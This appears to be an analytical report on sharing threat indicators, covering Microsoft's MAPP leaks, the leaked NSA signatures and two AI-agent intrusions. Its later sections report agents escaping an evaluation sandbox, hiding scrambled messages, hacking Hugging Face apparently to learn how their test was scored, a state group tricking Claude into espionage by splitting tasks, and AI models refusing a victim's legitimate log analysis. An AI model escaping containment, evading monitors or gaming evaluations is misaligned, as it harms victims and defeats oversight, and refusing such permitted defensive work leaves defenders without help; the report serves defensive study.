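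Microsoft requires members to write their own signatures and, within 30 days of each release, to list the flaws they covered and provide data on how the signatures performed. Microsoft can tell from these reports whether a member is using the information for defense, but a member could do that and also pass the information to hackers.

The only public measure of the time saved comes from Microsoft (2009), which cites the member Sourcefire. Sourcefire had needed about eight hours to analyze a patch, write its own proof-of-concept code and build a way to detect attacks, but needed only about two with Microsoft's information.

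Earlier notice gives members more time to test their signatures, but it also gives attackers longer to exploit a leak before anyone can install the patch. Microsoft has therefore given longer notice to members it trusts more. Under its older rules, every new member got 24 hours' notice. In 2013 the company began offering up to three days to firms with a long track record, according to CRN's *Microsoft Sharing Threat Intelligence Data With Incident Responders*. Under the current rules, Microsoft also considers the laws a member must obey.

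| Tier | Notice before the patches | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Members that must report vulnerabilities to a government, who get general information and no proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Members with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members with no such duty, who also share threat data with Microsoft |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited members with no such duty, who help test Microsoft's guidance |

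### The leak of 2012

The only leak that Microsoft has publicly traced to a member began with a flaw that Luigi Auriemma, an Italian researcher, found in the Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people control a Windows computer from another machine. In May 2011 he sold his test code to the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. Microsoft received the code the next month and in November turned his packet of data into a program that exploited the flaw, according to Redmond Magazine's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* (2012).

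Microsoft released the patch on March 13, 2012. Two days later it learned that code for triggering the flaw was public. Researchers had found the code on a Chinese website, and Auriemma recognized his own packet in it. According to an article on Vulners, he was sure nobody else had produced the same packet because he had modified it by hand. The code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what the company had sent to MAPP members.

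In May 2012, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had broken its nondisclosure agreement and that Microsoft had expelled it. Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech or what exactly the company had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. SecurityWeek tried to reach DPTech but could not. Microsoft's finding establishes a breach of contract, but DPTech's motive is unknown, and no public evidence shows that it acted for the Chinese government.

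The public code could crash a computer but not take it over, and anyone who had installed the patch was safe from it. But Auriemma told SC Media that it gave attackers a starting point for a more dangerous exploit. It is also unclear whether anyone had the code before the patch came out, when no customer could have installed a fix.

Auriemma's packet helped investigators because it was unique. A sender could deliberately give each recipient a slightly different version of the test code, so that a leaked copy would identify its source. This would not catch a recipient who learned the flaw from the code and wrote a new exploit.

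### The Exchange attacks and China's reporting rule

In early 2021 hackers broke into Exchange email servers around the world. Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group it calls Hafnium. It also suspected at least two Chinese members of MAPP of leaking information about the Exchange flaws, according to Claims Journal (2025). Microsoft does not appear to have named those companies or published evidence against them.

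A new Chinese rule on vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. According to Claims Journal, any company or researcher that identifies a vulnerability must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rule came months after the Exchange attacks, so it cannot explain them, but it means that anyone who warns a Chinese company about a flaw may also be warning the Chinese state. A nondisclosure agreement offers little protection if the law requires the company to disclose.

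It is less clear that a company "identifies" a flaw when Microsoft tells it about one. Microsoft does not rely on that distinction and now asks applicants to disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to others. The Chinese government could also get the information without the rule. Experts told ProPublica that Chinese companies and citizens can hardly refuse a direct request from the security services. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that, according to experts, Chinese security companies are also more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking. But it also quotes the researcher Mei Danowski, who thought it reasonable for Microsoft to work with long-established Chinese firms that have large global businesses and are not under sanctions.

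If the 48-hour deadline for reporting flaws to the ministry covers those that Microsoft reveals, a company that hears five days before a patch must report the flaw at least three days before the patch is released. With only 24 hours' notice, a company can wait until the patch is public and still meet the deadline, although it may choose to report at once.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

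In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro. Microsoft prepared a patch for July 8. It alerted MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that hackers were trying to exploit SharePoint by July 7, the day before the patch. They then found a way around the patch, and Microsoft had to issue a stronger one. The attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft identified two of the groups as Chinese state hackers and had moderate confidence that a third, which deployed ransomware, was based in China.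 The Chinese government denied any involvement.

Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative argued that someone must have leaked the details, mainly because the attackers' method already worked against a patch that Microsoft had not yet released. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) first reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating whether the leak came from MAPP. Microsoft has not disclosed what it found. In August its spokesperson, David Cuddy, said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause."

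The dates fit a leak from MAPP, but they do not show that a Chinese member was responsible. The alerts went out 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, probably because Microsoft gave different tiers different amounts of notice. A Chinese company with the basic 24 hours would have received its alert on July 7, when the attacks were already starting, and would have had only hours to pass the details to hackers. A member alerted on June 24 would have had almost two weeks. Claims Journal reports that Chinese members received at least 24 hours' notice, but does not say whether any got more.

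The attackers may have had another source. ProPublica found that engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, including the version the hackers attacked, though it is unclear whether any of them played a part. The hackers may also have found the flaw themselves.

China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details of the suspected leaks or of Microsoft's response. It said all countries face cybersecurity challenges and should address them together through dialogue and cooperation.

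### Less detail and shorter notice

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These members would instead get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patches. Microsoft confirmed the change on August 20. It also revealed that it had closed the centers in China where officials could inspect its source code for hidden backdoors. Nobody had visited one since 2019.

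Chinese companies have stayed in the program, although FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from an American think tank, describes the change as a cutoff. Microsoft's current member list includes Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs. The current rules give these members six hours' notice, whereas the spokesperson had described none. The rules are undated, so it is unclear whether Microsoft later relaxed its policy. Under either arrangement, a company could wait until the patch was public and still report within 48 hours.

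Six hours might be enough for a company with full details, since Sourcefire needed two. But a company with only a general description may not know what an attack looks like, and it has no code for testing a signature. It may have to wait for the patch and analyze it, as Sourcefire did before the program existed.

Microsoft has therefore reduced the explanation to a general description, which is not a defensive artifact because no security product can run it. A finished signature would be more useful to the recipient, but it would also reveal something about the flaw, and Microsoft would have to adapt it to each company's product.

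Indicators of compromise could not have filled the gap either, because there are no traces to share until someone exploits a flaw. Microsoft could publish such indicators for SharePoint only after the attacks had begun. Its public post lists 19 file hashes, five IP addresses and ready-made searches that defenders could run on their own systems. Chinese companies could use these like anyone else. But the hackers had already begun varying the name of one malicious file, so a search for the exact original name would have missed some copies.

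Microsoft also has a separate branch of MAPP that shares artifacts without early warnings. It gives incident responders and other trusted security organizations that may not qualify for full membership a list of malicious web addresses, along with hashes of genuine Microsoft files to help them avoid false positives.

There are no public figures on how much the 2025 change reduced protection. Going by Sourcefire's experience, a company that lost all its advance information might finish each signature about six hours later. That estimate comes from one company in 2009, and AI tools have probably shortened the analysis since. The delay would matter most to customers of Chinese security products who are slow to install patches, including some outside China, and would have little effect on anyone who installs a working patch immediately.

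A state could control the timing of a warning in the same way. In the invented theft, State A could have its own companies patch the weight-distribution software before it sent State B the patch, which would reveal the flaw to State B's engineers. But the thieves could use the flaw against State B's companies while State A waited.

It is also hard to show that Microsoft's change has prevented any leaks. Two specialists welcomed it when it was announced, before there were any results to judge it by. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne called it "fantastic" because Chinese members have to respond to incentives from their government, and Childs thought it positive but a little late. Microsoft says it takes confidential steps to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot easily tell which precautions work.

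If the new rules had applied to the SharePoint patch, Chinese members would have heard about the flaw on July 8 at the earliest, so they could not have been the source of attacks that began on July 7. But members in other countries would still have received the details days earlier, and Microsoft's engineers in China would have continued working on the software.

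## The leaked NSA signatures for other states' malware

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The tools included a set of short signatures that NSA hackers used to check whether another state's malware was already on a computer they had broken into. The signatures came with almost no explanation, because the NSA told even its own hackers little about what they detected. The leak gave the signatures to every rival at once, and it shows how much a signature alone reveals to unintended recipients.

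### What the NSA's hackers could do with them

The signatures came from Territorial Dispute, a team the NSA set up after hackers stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American defense contractors in 2007, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018). The team was supposed to spot such operations while they were under way. Later it also helped protect the NSA's own operations. Foreign spies on a computer the NSA had hacked could steal its tools or watch its hackers work, and careless ones could attract an investigation that exposed the NSA too.

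The team labeled its signatures only by number, from SIG1 to SIG45. Each one checked a computer for traces such as a file with a particular name, a snippet of code or a change to the operating system's settings. Most used two to five traces, although researchers can usually collect dozens for a state hacking group. One intelligence official told The Intercept that two or three are enough if they are well chosen. According to SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices*, the outside researchers who studied the signatures suspected that the NSA also wanted to tell its operators as little as possible and to lose less if someone stole the tools.

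A separate file listed more than 5,000 names, mainly of drivers, programs that run deep inside the operating system. Each name came with a short instruction, most commonly "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK". Other entries marked a file as dangerous malware or as a friendly tool, with an instruction to get help.

Operators could follow these instructions without knowing whose malware they had found. For example, SIG8 detected Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. The team added the signature in 2010, when Stuxnet was spreading out of control, and a former official described "cleanup efforts". Any operator could run the check, even though very few people were allowed to know about the Stuxnet operation.

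The lack of explanation also led to mistakes. *King of the Hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2019) notes that operators sometimes abandoned a computer because of an "unknown" file that belonged to a common CD-burning program. An operator who found something on the list could at least ask a colleague who knew more, but State B could not count on having that option.

### From a file name to a working program

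Boldizsár Bencsáth and colleagues at CrySyS Lab, a security laboratory in Budapest, spent about a year trying to identify what the signatures detected. They published their report, *Territorial Dispute – NSA's perspective on APT landscape*, in March 2018. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group, usually one that works for a state.)

They searched Google for the traces and compared them with their own archive of about 150 terabytes of malware. Wordfence had found the web shell from the Grizzly Steppe report in a similar way. The method can work even with a single file name, because malware often contains the names of the files it will create.

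The search produced thousands of malware samples. The team matched SIG1 to Agent.btz, a worm that had infected the US military's classified network and that investigators attributed to Russia. It matched SIG25 to Dark Hotel, a group probably based in South Korea. The team was certain about only a handful of the groups but had plausible guesses for many others.

The signatures contained almost nothing about how the malware worked. They pointed to samples, and readers had to learn the rest by analyzing those samples or from analyses that others had already published. How hard the malware was to reconstruct therefore depended less on the wording of a signature than on whether the reader had a copy of the malware and could recognize it. For example, one of the traces in SIG32 led to a security company's entry on malware first detected in 2010, but the entry did not connect the malware to a state.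 Bencsáth thought it might belong to an unknown group.

### The entries nobody recognized

Outsiders have since identified several of the remaining entries. The table counts from the leak in April 2017.

| Entry | What outsiders identified | Time after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures for already known groups | Agent.btz, Stuxnet, Dark Hotel and others | About 11 months |
| SIG27 | DarkUniverse, an unknown spying operation | 9 to 20 months |
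| A further signature | Nazar, an unknown hacking group | About 3 years |
| "fast16" in the driver list | A program for sabotaging calculations | 9 years |

Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* explains that the Russian security company identified SIG27 in 2018. The finding was public by November 2019, when Tkachenko (2019) summarized it in *Newly Discovered DarkUniverse APT Linked to ItaDuke Operations*. Once Kaspersky had samples, it could describe the operation in detail. The hackers sent each victim a tailored email with a malicious document attached. Their software then recorded keystrokes, copied emails and took screenshots, and received commands through an account on a cloud storage service. Kaspersky found about 20 victims, in countries including Iran, Russia and Syria, and believed there had been many more.

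The hackers also compiled a fresh copy of the malware for each email, so hashes would have been a poor way to detect it.

In 2020, Guerrero-Saade identified the group behind another signature, and named it Nazar.

The fast16 entry in the driver list took the longest to identify. Its instruction, "Nothing to see here – carry on", was unlike any other. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) explained what the entry referred to. The security company published it in April 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Fast16*.

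SentinelOne was looking for the earliest malware with Lua, a small scripting language, built into it, not for the leaked name. Several of the most advanced hacking groups had used Lua this way, which is unusual. SentinelOne searched collections of malware from the mid-2000s for the distinctive bytes that Lua leaves in a file. One result was a dull-looking program from 2005, in which the developers had left the file path of a driver called fast16 on their own computer. That path connected the program to the NSA's list and to the driver itself.

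The driver altered certain engineering and scientific programs as the computer loaded them, so that they produced slightly wrong results. The program that carried the driver could spread to other computers on the same network, so a scientist who repeated the calculation on one of them would probably get the same wrong answer. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), Kaspersky's industrial security team, thought the malware's developers understood the systems they attacked almost as well as Stuxnet's developers did.

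SentinelOne then had to work out from signatures which programs the driver was meant to sabotage. The driver recognized them using 101 rules, each with a pattern of code to look for. The researchers turned these patterns into signatures and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The best candidates were three packages for simulating such things as car crashes, buildings and the movement of water. Public reports had linked one of them, LS-DYNA, to suspected Iranian work on nuclear weapons. Even with the full patterns and a large archive, SentinelOne could not identify all the targets or determine exactly what the sabotage was for.

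These cases are only weak evidence that a minimal signature can hide the mechanism for years, because the dates record when someone published an answer, and others may have found it much earlier. Bencsáth's team thought people might already have used the signatures to find unknown groups in the months before its own report. An intelligence service that did so would have had little reason to announce it.

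The nine years it took to find fast16 may also reflect a lack of attention more than difficulty. Someone had uploaded the 2005 program to VirusTotal, the scanning service, nearly a decade before SentinelOne's report, with the name fast16 readable inside it. Almost none of the service's scanners flagged it. Anyone able to search VirusTotal's files for that name might have found the program soon after the leak.

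Reconstruction may also become faster. In July 2026, SentinelOne announced that it had turned the fast16 investigation into a test of whether AI models could do the whole analysis on their own. A sender who wants the information behind a signature to stay secret for several years should not assume that readers will need as long to reconstruct it as they did after 2017.

However, many entries still had no public identification in 2019. Guerrero-Saade blamed this partly on how basic the traces were and partly on how little researchers could see of older operations. A signature for malware that no outsider has collected may reveal very little about the mechanism.

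### What the list showed about the NSA

Leakage about the sender's means of observation was the hardest of the three kinds for the NSA to avoid. The people who wrote a piece of malware know their own file names, so they did not need an archive or a year of research to recognize them in the leaked signatures. They could see that the NSA had detected them and change whatever it was looking for. Guerrero-Saade considers this the most obvious weakness of putting fixed indicators in a tool that someone might steal.

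DarkUniverse may be an example. Its operations stopped in 2017. Kaspersky thought the leak might have been the reason, or that the hackers might have moved on to more modern methods.

The NSA team numbered its signatures in the order it wrote them, so other readers could learn roughly when the NSA had discovered each operation. Bencsáth's team believed that SIG25 detected some of Dark Hotel's tools, and used the sequence to estimate that the NSA was tracking them in 2011, about three years before security companies exposed the group. Bencsáth's team also believed that SIG16 detected Flame, a spying program that Kaspersky discovered in 2012. If both identifications and the 2011 date are right, the NSA knew about Flame before the public did, because it wrote SIG16 before SIG25. Random labels would have hidden the order without making the operators' work harder.

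The instructions revealed more than the names they accompanied. A reader could infer from an entry marked "friendly" that the file probably belonged to the United States or an ally. The top of the driver list even gave the file names of the NSA's own malware next to their code names. Guerrero-Saade argues that this text file alone would have exposed a sizable part of the agency's tools. State A would take a similar risk if it sent State B a list of programs to ignore, to avoid false positives, and the list included anything that State A's intelligence services used.

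Gaps in the list were less reliable evidence. Regin, a spying program that the NSA's closest allies helped to develop, is not on it. Some of the leaked NSA tools share code with Regin, which suggests that the agency knew about it, though a rival might conclude from the list that it did not. Guerrero-Saade thinks the agency probably left Regin out to keep its secrets in separate compartments. The list also marks an early tool from a family called the Lamberts as friendly and a later one as unknown. In that case, the people who compiled the list may really not have recognized a friendly program's newer tools.

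The leaked signatures exposed much of what the NSA had seen of other states' malware, but not how it had obtained each trace. A file name could have come from an attack on an American network, from a computer the NSA had hacked, or from an informer. Malware authors who had used a file name against only one victim might have been able to narrow down the source, but other readers could not.

Slides leaked by Edward Snowden describe a way Canada's signals intelligence agency had to reduce this risk. Its software collected information from a hacked computer and sent it to the agency's servers, which compared it with what the agency knew about other hackers. Someone who captured the software would not have found the full set of signatures in it. State A could offer State B a similar service, but State B would have to send a rival detailed information about its own computers.

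A rival may also see a technical disclosure as a display of strength. The Chinese security company Antiy, a member of Microsoft's program, responded to the fast16 report with *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. Antiy agreed that fast16 was older than Stuxnet but argued that the gap was much shorter than the five years SentinelOne had given. The fast16 report came from a private company and concerned a two-decade-old program, so an official warning about a recent AI incident would invite more suspicion.

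### What a rival state would have in its archives

The researchers could identify malware only because they had large collections of it. A company with no archive would have learned little from a file name. A major rival state would have its own archives, including samples no public researcher has seen from attacks on its own networks.

Chinese hacking groups have used their own versions of NSA exploits, which suggests what such material may be worth. Check Point Research found that one group, APT3, built its version apparently without ever having the NSA's tool. Check Point thought the group might have worked from its own analysis of the underlying flaw. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) describes another Chinese group that was using a near-identical copy of a different NSA exploit by 2014, two years before the Shadow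 Brokers began leaking. It is not known how that group obtained the exploit. Neither group is known to have started from a signature, but both knew about NSA tools long before the public did. The years that outside researchers needed are therefore a poor estimate of how long a signature would hold up against a rival intelligence service.

A rival that has no sample of the malware may still get one, because a working signature helps it find the malware. In the invented theft, suppose State A sends State B a signature for the program that the thieves used to copy the weights, and nobody in State B has ever seen that program. At first, State B learns almost nothing from the signature about how the program works. If the thieves later attack a company in State B, the signature can detect the program, and State B's engineers can copy it from the infected computer and analyze it. They would then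 learn how it copies weights without setting off alarms, which State A had left out of the warning.

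## Indicators from two intrusions run by AI agents

The NSA's signatures matched malware that people had written by hand and used for years. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task, can write new code for each victim and change its approach within minutes. After two intrusions run largely by such agents, the companies involved explained a good deal about the method but published few indicators. A state that gave artifacts to a rival but withheld the mechanism would be doing the opposite.

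### Anthropic's report without indicators

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation that used its programming tool, Claude Code, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

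Anthropic described the method phase by phase. The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Their software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. It did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

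Anthropic published no addresses, domain names or file hashes. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. A consultant quoted by The Stack also complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for prompts, code samples and details of where the agents had failed. These all belong to the mechanism, so a list of addresses would have answered Beaumont's complaint without meeting her request.

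Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. It had not wanted to release them publicly, likely in part because the attackers would have read them too. The indicators might also have shown how Anthropic traced the group to China, and Klein said he could not reveal all of that evidence. SC Media suggested that confirming such an attack can also take time for reasons such as victims finishing their own investigations and governments coordinating before they name a culprit.

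Outsiders can't tell how much the private indicators helped. The group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, so hashes of those tools would have matched much harmless activity. Its server addresses would probably have been more useful. The most distinctive trace was speed. The agents sustained several operations per second, which no human operator could do. But Anthropic measured that rate in requests to Claude, and each victim would have seen only its own share of the activity.

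Anthropic has since begun to publish indicators in some cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists indicators for a Russian espionage group and names the group's malware.

### What defenders received after the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with some of their safeguards turned off on ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they found flaws in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages, and used those flaws to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face using login credentials they had found online and flaws they discovered in its systems.

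Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

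Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains in a few sentences that the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to other systems. The company had extracted indicators of compromise from its logs but listed none. It did recommend that users replace their access tokens (the strings of characters that programs use to log in), which they could do without understanding the attack.

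OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. The Record noted that OpenAI's first account described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face, the victim, described a malicious dataset. On July 27 Hugging Face published a much longer timeline, covering about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It gave times to the minute and quoted the agents' commands. But in the extracts Willison (2026) reproduced, Hugging Face had replaced an IP address and the body of a malicious program with placeholders.

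In August OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed chronology. It named two administrator accounts that the agents had created on OpenAI's own server, but other defenders could not use those names. The agents had also kept stolen credentials and attack programs for several days in an account on an outside storage service, which the report called "Organization 1". The report did not name that account, though other organizations could have searched their logs for it.

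| Publication | Explanation | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | The method, phase by phase | None in public; indicators went to partners |
| Hugging Face, July 16, 2026 | A short outline | Advice to replace access tokens |
| Hugging Face, July 27, 2026 | Commands and times | Some file names; at least one address removed |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The flaws used and a chronology | Account names on its own server; the outside account withheld |
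| Wijk and colleagues, August 2026 | The agents' reasoning and cooperation | None meant for detection |

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent investigation. It cut some figures and limited verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues attributed these limits to intellectual property concerns and wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The cuts therefore protected information about OpenAI's models more than information about the attack.

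The companies could safely explain the attack partly because they had already closed the main routes the agents had used. The missing addresses and account names may have belonged to third parties. Explaining an attack could be riskier for a state warning a rival early in an incident, since its own companies might still have the flaw.

### How private indicators connected the two investigations

The unpublished indicators were most useful in a private exchange between the two companies. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company had yet connected the attack to OpenAI's agents.

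On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. These matches let the companies link two investigations that had begun separately.

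OpenAI and Hugging Face did not need a theory of how the agents had escaped or why they had attacked to match their indicators. They could do it because both had kept their records and were willing to compare them. If they had compared indicators on July 17, OpenAI might have stopped the evaluations before July 19, when agents took administrator control of part of its research infrastructure. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed the server's name by then.

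States could use the same method to find out whether they are investigating the same attacker. But some of these indicators were working credentials, so a state that sent a rival a stolen password before its owner had changed it would give the rival access to the account.

### Why addresses and hashes could not stop the agents

An indicator that helps investigators afterwards may be useless for blocking an attack. The agents in the July attack worked from many short-lived sandboxes, computing environments that they used and then abandoned. By the time a defender had listed the address of one sandbox, the agents could have moved to another.

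They also sent their commands through ordinary public services. noze describes more than a hundred single-use addresses on a website that records whatever anyone sends to it, which programmers normally use for testing. The agents left other messages on text-sharing sites and in public datasets on Hugging Face itself. A defender could block a whole testing site and accept the inconvenience to its programmers, but Hugging Face could hardly block its own platform. Lists of suspicious domains would not have caught this traffic because all these services have good reputations.

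Searching the messages for known text would not have worked well either, because the agents compressed and scrambled what they sent. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered by working out the scrambling key.

The agents' speed made late indicators even less useful. According to OpenAI, the agents went from their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Most of the scanner feeds in the 2019 study would typically have taken longer than that to list a new address.

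File hashes have a similar problem. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until none detected it. Each new version may escape old signatures as well as old hashes. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders write them. The case is early evidence that AI agents shorten the time that hashes stay useful.

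A rival in contact with such attackers could also pass them State A's signatures, so that they could test new malware against them.

### A rule that watches what a program does

A behavioral indicator avoids some of these problems because an agent that changes its code and servers still has to take certain steps. The security company Elastic listed rules in its own products that could detect each stage of the July attack. Elastic sells those products, so it had an interest in finding that the rules matched. Its demonstration used made-up data based on public accounts, and it did not claim to cover every variation the agents tried. The table gives a simplified version of Elastic's analysis.

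| Stage | What the agents did | What an existing rule watches for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Ran commands on a machine that processes datasets | A data-processing program starting a command line or a download tool |
| Theft of credentials | Collected passwords and keys | A program searching for secrets it does not normally need |
| Spread | Used stolen identities on other systems | An account asking for many secrets, or working from an unfamiliar place |
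| Communication | Sent scrambled data through public services | A program encoding data and then contacting an unusual site |

The first rule monitors a company's data-processing program, which opens files that customers upload and converts them to another format. Security software on the machine records every program that starts and which program started it. The rule raises an alarm if the data processor starts a command line or a file-download tool. It needs no address or hash, and it would work against a human attacker who used a different flaw.

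Harmless activity can also trigger it. Some data processors call a command line to unpack an archive or convert an image. Engineers may open one on the same machine to find a fault, and an automatic update may start a download. The company therefore has to learn what its machines normally do and exempt that activity. Elastic recommends basing exemptions on each machine's role and on which program started which, and warns against exempting everything an approved AI agent does. A broad exemption would also hide an attack that came through the exempted program.

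The rule would not have caught the first theft from Hugging Face, because the agents initially made the data processor open private files on its own machine, which required no new program. OpenAI's chronology lists the first confirmed disclosure at 4:38 a.m. on July 11 and the first confirmed command at 4:07 p.m. During those eleven and a half hours, the agents already had some of Hugging Face's credentials. A rule about unusual use of credentials might have caught them earlier.

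Behavioral rules fired at both companies, which is better evidence than Elastic's demonstration. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a program trying many entry points on its research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but decided the run did not need to stop. The alert that led OpenAI to act, on July 19, was about unusual requests involving account identities.

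According to noze, several security systems at Hugging Face detected parts of the attack but did not rate the signals as serious enough or link them in time. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, adds that the early probes were each too minor to trigger an alarm. Hugging Face eventually found the intrusion by using an AI model to sort through the alerts and look for connections.

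These failures came more from poor judgment about alarms than from missing rules. A state could help a rival with a short note on which alarms are urgent. For example, the note could advise cutting off a machine at once if credential theft occurs soon after a data processor starts a command line. This would reveal the order of two steps but not the flaw.

State A would reveal even less by recommending decoys, because it could do so without describing any attack. The SANS Institute recommends planting false credentials and systems because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a false password, so anyone who does is very likely an intruder. State B would have to build the decoys itself and keep their locations secret.

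OpenAI has another kind of behavioral indicator that most victims lack. It now monitors the reasoning its models write as they work, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the agents' commands but not the reasoning behind them. A rival state could use such a monitor only on agents it ran itself, and the monitor might help if those agents had similar faults.

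### When the receiver's AI refuses the data

Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyze its logs because nobody could quickly read more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models that other companies sell access to. These models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone planning one. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

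Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model helped reconstruct the order of events, decode the agents' messages, list the credentials the agents had touched and extract indicators. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. The company ran the model on its own computers, which kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in-house.

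Safeguards did not block Anthropic, which reported using Claude extensively to analyze the 2025 espionage operation, but Anthropic controls the model and Hugging Face was an outside customer. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access program for cyber defense, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such arrangements work best if defenders make them before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises defenders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material.

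A receiver may therefore be unable to process an artifact it is sent. The risk is greatest with raw material such as logs, commands and samples of malicious code. A finished rule can run in ordinary security software without an AI model. But State B would want to check a rival's rule before installing it, and an AI model asked to do the check might refuse. State B would also hesitate to send the package to a model run by a company in State A, because the company could then see what State B was investigating. A capable model on State B's own computers would solve both problems if its safeguards allowed the work, and GLM-5.2 suggests that China, at least, would have one.

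### What the rules reveal about the agents

Most of the rules on Elastic's list would tell a rival little about AI. Attackers were making servers start command lines long before language models existed, and Elastic already had a rule to detect it. State A could therefore send State B a list of existing public rules to switch on. It could shorten the list by using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that gives each common attack technique a number. Elastic summarized the July attack with about ten of these numbers, which identify techniques such as using a valid account or searching for unprotected credentials, but not the flaws in Artifactory or Hugging Face's software.

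The selection of indicators would still reveal something about the agent's abilities. If the list covered every stage from entry to theft and State A said that an AI agent was responsible, State B could conclude that the agent had probably managed the whole sequence. The list would reveal less if State A did not mention AI, but then State B might not expect such a fast attack.

Rules for telling an agent from a human disclose more about the agents. Elastic repeats several signs that Hugging Face's staff noticed. The agents sometimes repeated an action that had already succeeded, or followed a skilled step with a garbled command. Their searches contained the names of benchmarks, which revealed their goal. These signs show what the agents could do and where they were unreliable. A rival could use the list to train its own agents to avoid such mistakes. Elastic recommends the signs only as supporting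 evidence, and better agents may stop showing them.

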